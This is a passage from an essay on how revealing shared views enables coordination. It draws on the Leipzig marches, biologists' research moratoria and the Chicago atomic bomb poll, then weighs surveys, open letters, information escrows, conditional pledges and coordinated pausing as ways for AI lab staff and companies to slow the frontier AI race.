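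Lohmann analysed 42 Monday demonstrations in Leipzig between 1989 and 1991 as an informational cascade, in which each turnout changed what onlookers believed and so affected the next one. Marching past armed police revealed more about people's opinions than answering a poll did, because marchers risked losing their jobs or their freedom. Onlookers also compared each crowd with the one they had expected. A few hundred known dissidents would have surprised nobody, but when moderate people joined in, others could infer that discontent was widespread. In Lohmann's account, people learned from the demonstrations how bad the regime was as well as how many others disliked it, and the demonstrations slowly died out once they had little left to reveal.

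An example from Lohmann shows how the same people might either revolt or stay at home. Ten people would each gain 1 from a change of regime, which happens if at least three of them revolt. Each knows her own cost of joining, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If everyone expects the others to stay at home, nobody joins. In two other stable outcomes, each person joins if her cost is below a cut-off, which is about 0.036 in one and about 0.28 in the other. The chance that at least three people revolt is about 0.5% with the lower cut-off and 57% with the higher one, although people want the regime gone equally in both cases.

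The decisive march took place on 9 October. In *The Triumph of Nonviolence in Leipzig*, Schneider (1990) recalls that the authorities told mothers to collect their children from city-centre nurseries by three in the afternoon, and that thousands of extra units of blood were ready. Three thousand police waited with riot gear, dogs and armoured trucks. The conductor Kurt Masur, two other well-known residents and three local party secretaries appealed for calm and promised a dialogue with the government. At about 6.25 pm, faced with 70,000 marchers, the armed units withdrew. West German television quickly spread the news, according to *9 October in Leipzig*, so people across the country learned how many had marched and that the security forces had let them.

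The news that the security forces had held back may have mattered more than the size of the crowd. Marching was now much less dangerous, so even people who had always known what their neighbours thought had a new reason to join. The reduced danger therefore explains at least part of the growth from 70,000 marchers to more than 300,000.

Opp, Voss and Gern (1995), in *Origins of a Spontaneous Revolution*, stress that no group organised the gathering on 9 October. An organiser was less necessary because everybody knew that people assembled after the Monday prayers for peace. In late 1990, Opp and colleagues surveyed 1,300 Leipzig residents, many of whom said they had believed that their own actions could make a difference. The researchers took this as evidence that protesters overestimate their influence. Lohmann objected that the answers were equally consistent with accurate beliefs, and that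 people who knew the revolution had succeeded might remember more confidence than they had felt at the time. Memories of having felt alone before the marches are unreliable for the same reason.

The crowds also could not have won if Soviet troops had intervened again. Kramer argues that Soviet policy had changed by 1989, while the depth of popular opposition had not. That spring, at Mikhail Gorbachev's request, the Soviet leadership secretly decided not to use force in Eastern Europe, whatever happened to the communist governments there. It did not tell those governments because it feared demoralising them. After the Chinese army killed demonstrators in Beijing in June, the East German leaders concluded that they could crush opposition in the same way, but they knew they would need at least tacit Soviet approval. According to the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington,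 the Soviet Union advised them not to use force.

Kramer adds that Soviet restraint was not enough by itself, because the marchers did not know about Moscow's secret decision to stay out and still had to overcome their fear. The comparison with 1953 supports him on both points. Half a million people made their opposition public that year and lost because the Soviet Union was willing to fight them, while the public opposition of 1989 succeeded after the Soviets had decided not to intervene.

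### Biologists who held back

In July 1974, eleven American scientists, led by the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg, published a letter in *Science* and *Nature* about recombinant DNA, which researchers make by joining DNA from different organisms. They asked colleagues around the world to postpone experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and experiments that would put DNA from animal viruses into bacteria, because nobody yet knew how dangerous such bacteria might be.

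The letter revealed some existing concern. In 1971, Berg had postponed a plan to put DNA from a monkey tumour virus into gut bacteria after other scientists objected. At a conference in New Hampshire in 1973, most of those who voted supported sending a letter of concern to the National Academy of Sciences, and a much narrower majority supported publishing it. The vote showed the participants roughly how many of them were worried.

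But the Berg letter also created agreement. It alerted biologists who had not thought about the risks and gave the others a specific list of experiments to avoid. The signatories included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had pioneered the technique and had more to lose from a delay than almost anyone. Berg later recalled that researchers everywhere observed the moratorium. Nobody had asked them beforehand how many of their colleagues would observe it, so there is no way to tell whether they had underestimated one another.

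The moratorium lasted about seven months. In February 1975, some 140 participants met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide what should replace it. The organisers left biological weapons and the ethics of genetic engineering off the agenda. Many participants still objected to restrictions on their own work, and James Watson, who had signed the letter, now wanted the moratorium to end. But after three days of argument, only a handful voted against the organisers' statement, which allowed most experiments to resume with precautions that matched their estimated risk and deferred the most dangerous ones. The vote may have revealed a majority that was hard to detect while the objectors were talking. Some participants may also have voted out of self-interest, because lawyers had warned them the evening before that they might be liable for laboratory accidents.

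These scientists risked fairly little by pausing their work. Few laboratories had the necessary skills, so representatives of most of them could meet in one room. Many of the laboratories depended on public grants, and in 1976 the US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines that its grant holders had to follow. Researchers who waited seven months might lose a discovery to a rival, but they had no business at stake. Commercial interest was only beginning. Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's technique in November 1974, during the moratorium, and Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. In *Nature* in 2008, Berg advised scientists to deal with concerns about new technology as early as possible, because it would be too late once company researchers dominated a field, as they now do in frontier AI development.

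In December 2024, another group of scientists warned against creating mirror bacteria, at a much earlier stage, before anyone could make them. Many molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right gloves, but life uses only one. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms, and the immune systems of people, animals and plants might fail to recognise it. Kate Adamala and 37 other researchers argued in *Science* that nobody should create such organisms unless compelling evidence emerged that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. They also recommended that funders refuse to support the work.

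The mirror life group mostly created its agreement rather than uncovering it. Its members wrote that they were at first sceptical that mirror bacteria could pose major risks. Adamala had been working towards a mirror cell and gave up the project. Before the article came out, a worried biologist who thought that few colleagues shared her fear would probably have been right. Publication still mattered because it warned anyone considering such a project that many leading scientists would oppose it.

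These scientists gave up even less than the biologists of 1974. They estimated that mirror bacteria were at least a decade away. No company was earning money from mirror bacteria, whereas frontier AI labs already sell the product they would have to delay. The scientists also did not ask anyone to stop making individual mirror-image molecules, which are useful as drugs. Their restraint has not yet been seriously tested, but it will be if building a mirror cell becomes easy or somebody finds a profitable use for one.

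### The Chicago poll and the race with Germany

On 12 July 1945, four days before the first test of an atomic bomb, Farrington Daniels polled scientists at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, which he directed. Arthur Compton, his superior, had asked him to find out how they thought the United States should use the new weapon in the war against Japan. Each of 150 scientists chose one of five options.

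| Option (shortened) | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the bomb in the most effective military way | 23 | 15% |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| Give an experimental demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
| Demonstrate the bomb publicly but make no military use of it | 16 | 11% |
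| Keep it as secret as possible and do not use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

The results can be read as showing that 85% of the scientists opposed using the bomb at once for its full military effect, or that 61% accepted a military first use in Japan. The most popular option, a "military demonstration", could mean bombing an empty bay or a naval base with a town around it. Compton sent the results to the army on 24 July and said he also preferred this option. The order to use the bomb on a Japanese city went out the next day. The papers did not reach the office of the secretary of war until 1 August, while President Truman was abroad, and he probably never saw them. The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August. Compton and Daniels published the figures in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1948.

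It is unclear whether the poll revealed hidden agreement, because Daniels did not ask the scientists to guess how their colleagues would vote. Some of their concern was already visible inside the laboratory, where 70 people signed a petition by the physicist Leo Szilard that same month. It asked the president not to use the bomb unless Japan knew the detailed terms of surrender and still refused. If the scientists had learned the poll's results immediately, they could have protested more strongly, but by then they had done most of their work on the bomb. The decision belonged to officials who had made their plans without waiting for the poll.

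Many scientists had joined the project because they feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. But German officials had decided in 1942 not to attempt a full-scale programme, and in November 1944 an American intelligence mission found papers in Strasbourg showing that German physicists were nowhere near a weapon. If the project had continued only because of fear of Germany, this discovery should have stopped it.

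The physicist Joseph Rotblat is the only scientist known to have resigned from the atomic bomb project on grounds of conscience before the war ended. He left Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, at the end of 1944 after hearing that the Germans had abandoned their project. In a 1985 essay, he recalled that colleagues most often told him they stayed out of scientific curiosity. Others hoped that the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers.

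Secrecy is part of the explanation, since it kept many scientists from learning about the German failure or discussing it freely. But officials who knew about it also continued. They wanted to end the war with Japan, they had spent about two billion dollars, and some were already thinking about the Soviet Union. Rendall and colleagues suspect that China is not racing to superintelligence. Even if American officials became convinced of this, they too might find other reasons to continue.

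### What the successes had in common

In each successful case, the people who learned of the agreement could act on it themselves. Parents decided whether to bind their daughters' feet, Leipzig residents whether to march, and biologists which experiments to run. The Chicago scientists could only advise. Employees of frontier labs have more power than those scientists had, because their companies need them and they can resign, but executives decide when to train and release a model.

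The successful groups also agreed on something definite. Families in the pledge societies knew what they had promised, the marchers knew where to be on Monday evening, and Berg's group listed the experiments to avoid. The Chicago scientists' favourite option left unclear what the army should do. The July 2026 statement on pacing has a similar weakness, since its signatories did not say when they would want AI development to slow down or by how much.

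The sacrifice or risk of acting on the agreement was also tolerable, or became so as more people joined. Biologists gave up a few months' work, or projects they could not yet carry out. The first marchers in Leipzig took a great risk, but each larger crowd made it harder for the police to punish any one person. Families who pledged not to bind their daughters' feet could marry their children to one another and ignore families who had not made the pledge. AI companies that slowed down together could not ignore a lab outside the agreement in the same way.

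Finally, nobody who could have defeated these efforts was determined to do so. China's new government banned footbinding, the Soviet leadership did not use its troops in East Germany against the marchers, and the biologists' main funder turned their restraint into rules. A coordinated slowdown of AI would need similar support, or at least tolerance, from the US and Chinese governments.

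## Surveys, open letters and conditional pledges as ways to reveal agreement

In February 2026, the Pentagon was pressing Google and OpenAI to let it use their AI for domestic mass surveillance and for weapons that kill without human oversight, uses that Anthropic had refused to allow. Employees of the two companies responded with an open letter asking their leaders to stand together. They wrote that the Pentagon was trying to divide the companies by making each afraid that the other would give in first, and added, "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand" (Axios, *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits*, 2026).

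The Google and OpenAI employees who signed an open letter supporting Anthropic were applying premise 4, that revealing agreement makes coordination possible, to a dispute of their own. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reported more than 450 signatures, almost 400 of them from Google, and the total later approached 900. Staff at each company could now see that people at the other agreed with them. The companies' executives were harder to unite, and by March Amodei was calling OpenAI's approach to its own Pentagon deal "safety theater" (Fortune, 2026).

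Organisers could reveal agreement about the AI race through an open letter, an anonymous survey or conditional pledges to act. They could also withhold the names of signatories until enough people have signed.

| Instrument | What becomes known | Who learns it | Cost of taking part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous staff survey | The share who hold a view, and the share their colleagues guess | Anyone who reads the results | A few minutes and a small risk of exposure |
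| Open letter | Who supports a particular text | Everyone, including managers and rivals | A public name from the first day, unless the signatory stays anonymous |
| Names in escrow | At most a count until enough people sign, then the names | The escrow agent, then everyone | Trust in the agent, and a public name only in company |
| Conditional pledge | How many would act if others did | Depends on the design | Possibly income or a job, but only if enough others pledge |

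Of the four methods, only the survey reaches people who would never sign anything, and only it records what people think their colleagues believe. It is therefore the only one that can measure a perception gap. But answering a survey doesn't commit anyone to anything, and people often say they would make sacrifices and then don't.

A survey can also help organisers design a pledge. Suppose they ask everyone at one lab how large a walkout would have to be for them to join, and find that 40 people would join a walkout of 50, 130 would join one of 100, and 180 would join one of 200. A pledge that takes effect at 50 signatures would fail because only 40 people would sign it, and one that takes effect at 200 would fail because only 180 would. A threshold of 100 could succeed, but without the survey the organisers would have to guess that number.

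Open letters provide a rough measure of fear, because signatories can usually choose whether to give their names. In 2024, a group of mostly current and former OpenAI employees asked AI companies not to retaliate against people who disclose risks, and about half of them signed anonymously, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). About half of the early signatories in February 2026 also signed anonymously. In July, when Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement on pacing, fewer than a quarter of signatories withheld their names. The letters made different requests, so the lower share doesn't prove that staff had become less afraid, but it suggests that an employer's approval makes it easier to sign openly.

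### Promises that bind only if others join

A conditional pledge is a form of assurance contract, a promise to contribute that takes effect only if enough other people also promise. Crowdfunding sites use such contracts. An organiser announces a project, a funding target and a deadline, and backers promise particular sums. The site charges the backers only if their promises reach the target by the deadline.

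The earlier assurance game shows why conditional pledges help. A lab got 10 if both labs held back and 3 if both raced, but it needed to be 50% confident that its rival would hold back before doing so itself. Now suppose each lab can promise to hold back, and the promise lapses unless the other lab makes it too. Each lab gets 10 if both promise and 3 if either refuses, because then both race. So promising is never worse than refusing, however little a lab trusts its rival.

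The labs must still keep the promise. In the assurance game they would want to, since a lab that broke it while its rival held back would earn 7 instead of 10. In the prisoner's dilemma, that lab would earn 12, so the contract would need penalties. Even a small drawback to promising, such as a risk of exposure, can also put people off, because someone who expects too few others to join would gain nothing from a promise that lapses.

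An information escrow attaches the same kind of condition to a disclosure. Ayres and Unkovic (2012), in *Information Escrows*, designed one for victims of sexual harassment, who may be willing to support another accuser but not to be the only one. At a university, it would work like this:

1. A student writes a complaint about a professor and deposits it with an independent agent.
2. The agent checks that she has a valid university email address and keeps the complaint confidential.
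3. The agent looks for other complaints about the same professor.
4. If there is at least one, the agent forwards them all to the authorities together. Otherwise hers stays locked away, unless she decides to proceed alone.

Ayres and Unkovic compare the victims' situation to a stag hunt in which the hunters don't know whether there are any other hunters. With the escrow, nobody has to knowingly go first. It also makes matching complaints more believable, because no student could have copied another's story.

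In Ayres and Unkovic's simulation, the escrow raised the chance that a harassing professor would face an investigation from 27% to 31%, but almost three quarters of the deposits never found a match. When they raised the trigger from two complaints to three, 97% found no match, and the escrow slightly reduced the number of investigations. It also reduced them when most victims were already willing to complain openly, because some of those victims deposited a complaint that nobody ever saw. These results rest on guesses collected informally from professors and students, but the last result is relevant to frontier labs, where many staff now criticise the race under their own names. An escrow could lead some of them to deposit their criticism instead, and it would stay hidden if too few colleagues did the same.

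Depositors could also choose their own triggers. Ayres and Unkovic imagine five people who ask for 4, 99, 2, 3 and 4 complaints, in that order. The first four deposits trigger nothing, because no group among them is large enough to satisfy all its members. The fifth completes a group of four people who would each accept four complaints, so the agent can release those four and keep the complaint of the person who wanted 99. This design might attract the most nervous people, but Ayres and Unkovic expect it to produce fewer investigations and doubt that depositors would understand it.

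Escrows have had mixed results. A Nebraska scheme for settling lawsuits received 252 confidential offers and settled one case. A dating escrow at Yale in 2004 collected 5,143 "crushes" from 773 people and found 856 matching pairs. A conditional letter at a frontier lab would have results like Yale's if many staff secretly agreed, and like Nebraska's if few did.

### The May 2026 proposal for researchers

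In May 2026, *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a post on an AI risk forum, proposed an assurance contract for individual researchers. Its author suspected that many researchers keep working on technology that worries them partly because they feel powerless to change its course alone. The public sees them working and concludes that the danger can't be serious. The author was inspired by the scientists who renounced mirror bacteria and wanted to give AI researchers a way to stop together. He or she was not in a position to organise the contract, and offered the plan to anyone who was.

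Each signatory would promise to stop working on AI capabilities for at least K months if at least N employees at each listed lab made the same promise. The author left both numbers open. The labs were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta AI, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Stopping could mean taking a holiday, a sabbatical or unpaid leave, walking out against company policy, or coming to the office and refusing to do anything but safety research.

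Lab employees would first answer a survey about whether they would sign any version of the pledge and what would stop them. If enough said they would sign, a secure website would collect signatures. People would sign with their real names and prove where they worked, but the website would keep the names confidential unless the pledge took effect. Meanwhile, it would publish the number of signatories at each company, labelling the companies only as "Org. A", "Org. B" and so on.

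Suppose a pledge takes effect only when 100 people have signed at each of three labs, and the tallies are 140, 120 and 30. The pledge is inactive, so nobody stops work and no names are released. It depends on the lowest tally, not the total of 290, so another thousand signatures at the first two labs would make no difference while the third is 70 short.

A signatory at any of the three labs can still learn from the tallies that at least 150 people at the other two would stop work with her, since her own lab accounts for at most 140 of the 290. The Anthropic employee who thought in 2025 that no meaningful group elsewhere shared their reasoning lacked this kind of evidence. It is also stronger than signatures on a letter, because these people have agreed to risk something. But the tallies don't show what share of each lab's staff has signed, and 140 people are 14% of a lab with 1,000 staff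 but under 3% of one with 5,000. Publishing each lab's size would show the share but also reveal which lab was which. The website could instead publish a rough range for each share, such as 2–5%.

The labels would not hide much anyway. After the July statement, anyone would guess that the largest tally belonged to Anthropic. If the website updated immediately, a manager could watch for a new signature after a heated meeting. Ayres and Unkovic foresaw this problem at universities. A harasser would learn very little from one more complaint at Yale as a whole, but might work out who complained if the total covered only its law school. They recommended reporting totals only for large groups and only on scheduled dates.

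Requiring every lab to reach the trigger protects signatories from having to stop work while a rival's staff continue, but it gives each lab's staff a veto. If each of the seven labs independently had a 70% chance of reaching the trigger, all seven would do so about 8% of the time, compared with 17% for five labs. In reality the chances are linked, because success at one lab would encourage staff at the others, but a single lab where staff are afraid to sign would still stop the pledge.

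### Names, jobs and visas

The website would have to confirm that a signatory works at a frontier lab without the lab finding out. The May proposal concedes that there is probably no risk-free way to do this. The obvious method is to send a message to her work address, but that leaves a trace on her employer's systems. She could instead show a payslip to a lawyer, but the lawyer would then know her name and could reveal it by mistake or under a court order.

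Cryptography can reduce how much an employee has to trust any one person. *Finding Safety in Numbers with Secure Allegation Escrows* (2018) describes a system that divides the escrow agent's job among several parties and keeps every identity secret until the thresholds chosen by the accusers are met. Its guarantees hold as long as a majority of the parties are honest. With five organisations in different countries, for example, an employer would have to corrupt at least three. The system protects names after people have signed, but someone must still check that the signers are real employees. Psst, a nonprofit that lets whistleblowers come forward anonymously and together, already runs a collective channel of this kind. The Applied Social Media Lab at Harvard, which began working with Psst in 2025, quotes a Boeing employee who thought contact with colleagues might have exposed the company's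 problems earlier.

If the pledge took effect, the signatures would no longer be secret and the signatories could lose their jobs. Some could not afford even the lost pay. Around two thirds of the top AI researchers in the United States were educated abroad, mostly in China and India. Those still on H-1B work visas would have 60 days after losing a job to find another employer to sponsor them. The pledge would be less risky for them if it let them take holiday they were owed or do safety research at their usual desk. Donors could also make an assurance contract of their own, promising money for lost wages and legal fees only if the pledge took effect.

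Staff at Alibaba and DeepSeek might face a government investigation as well as dismissal. An American organiser could not protect them from that and might make things worse by recruiting them. Dropping the Chinese labs would make the trigger easier to reach, but Western researchers who fear a Chinese lead might then refuse to sign. One compromise would be a short stoppage once the Western labs reach the trigger, and a longer one if the Chinese labs reach it too.

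### Would a walkout slow the labs?

One commenter on the May proposal suggested that AI progress might depend more on computing power and data than on researchers, in which case a walkout would delay little. The author replied that people generally thought the labs still needed their researchers, but accepted that a walkout might soon be unable to have a major effect. By then Claude was already writing most of Anthropic's new code, though writing code is a different job from deciding which experiments to run.

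Signatories' jobs matter more than their number. A hundred signatories would be about 1% of OpenAI's staff. The public list for *Pacing the Frontier* includes recruiters and sales staff as well as people who lead the training of new models. The next training run might be delayed if a hundred of the people who prepare and supervise it stopped work, but it would start on time if a hundred recruiters did. Organisers who wanted a delay would have to count signatures by role, but managers can identify small groups more easily.

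A walkout would also remove the most worried people from the labs and leave the work to their less worried colleagues. Refusing all work except safety research avoids this, and the commenter thought the pledge should explicitly require safety work. They also estimated that the labs they trusted least were only two to five months behind the leaders, so a year's pause would also need xAI's staff to take part.

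Even if AI systems could do all the strikers' work, the public would see from a strike that hundreds of experts had risked their jobs over the danger. Whether that is worth the sacrifice depends on whether governments respond, and if the strike visibly fails to delay anything, people could conclude that the strikers no longer matter.

### Conditional promises between companies

Most frontier labs have already promised to stop under some conditions, but those conditions concern their own models. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of about a dozen companies, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. The policies commonly include a commitment to halt deployment if a dangerous capability appears before the necessary protections are ready. A rival can learn from such a policy when the company would stop because of its own models, but not whether it would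 stop because others had.

OpenAI has long pledged to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. This conditional pledge is almost the reverse of a coordinated slowdown, because it would help the leader finish.

Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, a 2023 paper for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), proposed a scheme that makes companies stop for one another. It has five steps:

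1. Developers or outside auditors test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping to build biological weapons.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it and similar models, and stops publishing related research.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and do the same with their similar models.
4. The first developer contains the model, investigates the failure and adds protections.
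5. Work resumes once the model meets a safety threshold.

Companies would have to agree only on which test results would show that AI is dangerous, not on how dangerous it is. An executive who expects every model to pass can accept the scheme as readily as one who expects some to fail. This makes agreement easier, but companies would still disagree over which tests and thresholds to use, a choice Alaga and Schuett left to others.

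Alaga and Schuett described four ways to run their pausing scheme. Companies could pause voluntarily under public pressure, sign a contract with one another, all hire the same auditor, or obey a law. Alaga and Schuett thought the shared auditor was the most promising for now, because its tests would be consistent and it could see whether companies complied, but they eventually wanted a legal requirement. The weakness of a contract is that a company can break it and pay damages, which may be a small price for finishing first.

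Companies might also abuse the scheme by declaring a false alarm, either to hold back rivals if they were ahead or to catch up if they were behind. Alaga and Schuett suggested open testing and protection for whistleblowers, because several teams would have to keep such a deception secret. They thought fears of China catching up were overblown, partly because Chinese companies then had less incentive to build frontier models. Three years later that reason looks weak, since by Amodei's account American labs are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead.

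Antitrust law, the obstacle Felstead described, threatens the versions that companies could start on their own. The Sherman Act in the United States and Article 101 of the EU's founding treaty both prohibit agreements that restrict competition. Alaga and Schuett hoped that companies could avoid the problem by committing separately, without discussion, or by communicating only through an auditor. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) casts doubt on using an auditor. If one company's failed test obliges another to stop, the arrangement may work like an agreement to limit output, even though the two companies never speak. A pause required by law would not violate antitrust law, but companies can't create one by themselves.

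On 29 September 2026, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the president. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the accord calls for each company to have internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. It sets no penalties and does not mention how fast labs should develop AI. The omission of speed matters because, in the paper's economic model, labs respond to lower risk by racing faster. If audits make safety research more productive, this response cancels 26–34% of the gain.

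Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but wrote in a personal capacity, argues that companies and countries can make joint restraint more likely by credibly signalling that they are willing to hold back. But he adds that someone who thinks the danger is imaginary will race ahead regardless of what they expect others to do. An offer to pause if rivals pause still helps identify such people, since they have little reason to accept it.

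### How revelation can backfire

Publishing a low number of signatures can do more damage than publishing no number. Suppose 60 of a lab's employees would each join a pledge if they expected 40 others to, and the website shows 12 after a month. Everyone knows that the others have seen this number too, and people who were about to sign give up. Executives can also cite it as proof that their staff are content. According to the May proposal, a failed pledge would still help the case for regulation by showing that researchers can't be relied on to restrain the industry. That may be true, but it offers little to the employees who wanted to stop.

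Organisers can lower this risk by running the survey first and launching the pledge only if the results suggest it has a good chance of succeeding. They could also announce in advance that they won't publish tallies below 50. Readers would then know only that a missing tally was below 50, which is less discouraging than seeing that it was 12. A deadline helps too, because without one a pledge could stay at 30 signatures for years, and people would keep seeing how little support it had.

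Vague wording creates a different problem by making people think they agree when they don't. Fortune (2026) called the July statement "notably careful and slightly vague". OpenAI, in a response quoted by Mowshowitz, said the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future", while some of its employees wanted to slow down immediately. If a government took the signatures as support for a pause, many signatories would object, and the next letter would be harder to organise. Precise wording would lose signatures, but a letter could limit the loss by offering several statements of increasing strength, from "build the tools" to "stop training now". People could sign as many as they accept, and the counts would show how far they agree.

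Managers can also use the information these methods give colleagues. An open letter gives them names and job titles, and a tally shows them which offices to visit. They could have loyal employees sign a conditional pledge in bad faith until it reached its trigger and released everyone's name. To prevent this, the agent could privately ask each signatory to confirm before the release, and publish only if enough still agreed. But if signatories can withdraw, the others can rely on the pledge less. Ayres and Unkovic weighed the same choice for complaints and narrowly preferred barring withdrawals for a year or two, so that nobody could deposit a complaint just to find out whether others had. A work pledge needs more flexibility, if only because people change jobs.

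Signatories may also fail to keep their word. Publishing their names would put some pressure on them to keep it. Ayres and Unkovic describe a stronger device that a Denver addiction clinic used in the early 1970s. Patients left a letter confessing to their drug use, which the clinic would send to an employer or licensing board if they relapsed. A more humane option would be for researchers to deposit a month's salary, which they would lose if they kept working after the pledge was triggered.

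Finally, a pledge can succeed while rivals keep racing. A lab outside the list can hire the people who walked out or use the months to catch up. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* suggests that rivals would not necessarily speed up. In its model, if only one lab kept a pledge, the others would reduce the share of their computing power that goes into research from 50% to 35%. Countries are harder to reassure, because computing power keeps growing even during a pause that everyone obeys. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) points out that a country that secretly resumes work can therefore pass the most advanced existing models sooner than it could have at the start. The longer the pause lasts, the less time the other side has to notice and react. A pledge could therefore begin with a small K, perhaps two months, and continue only if outside inspectors confirm that the labs on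 the list, and the largest ones off it, have not used the time to train a bigger model.
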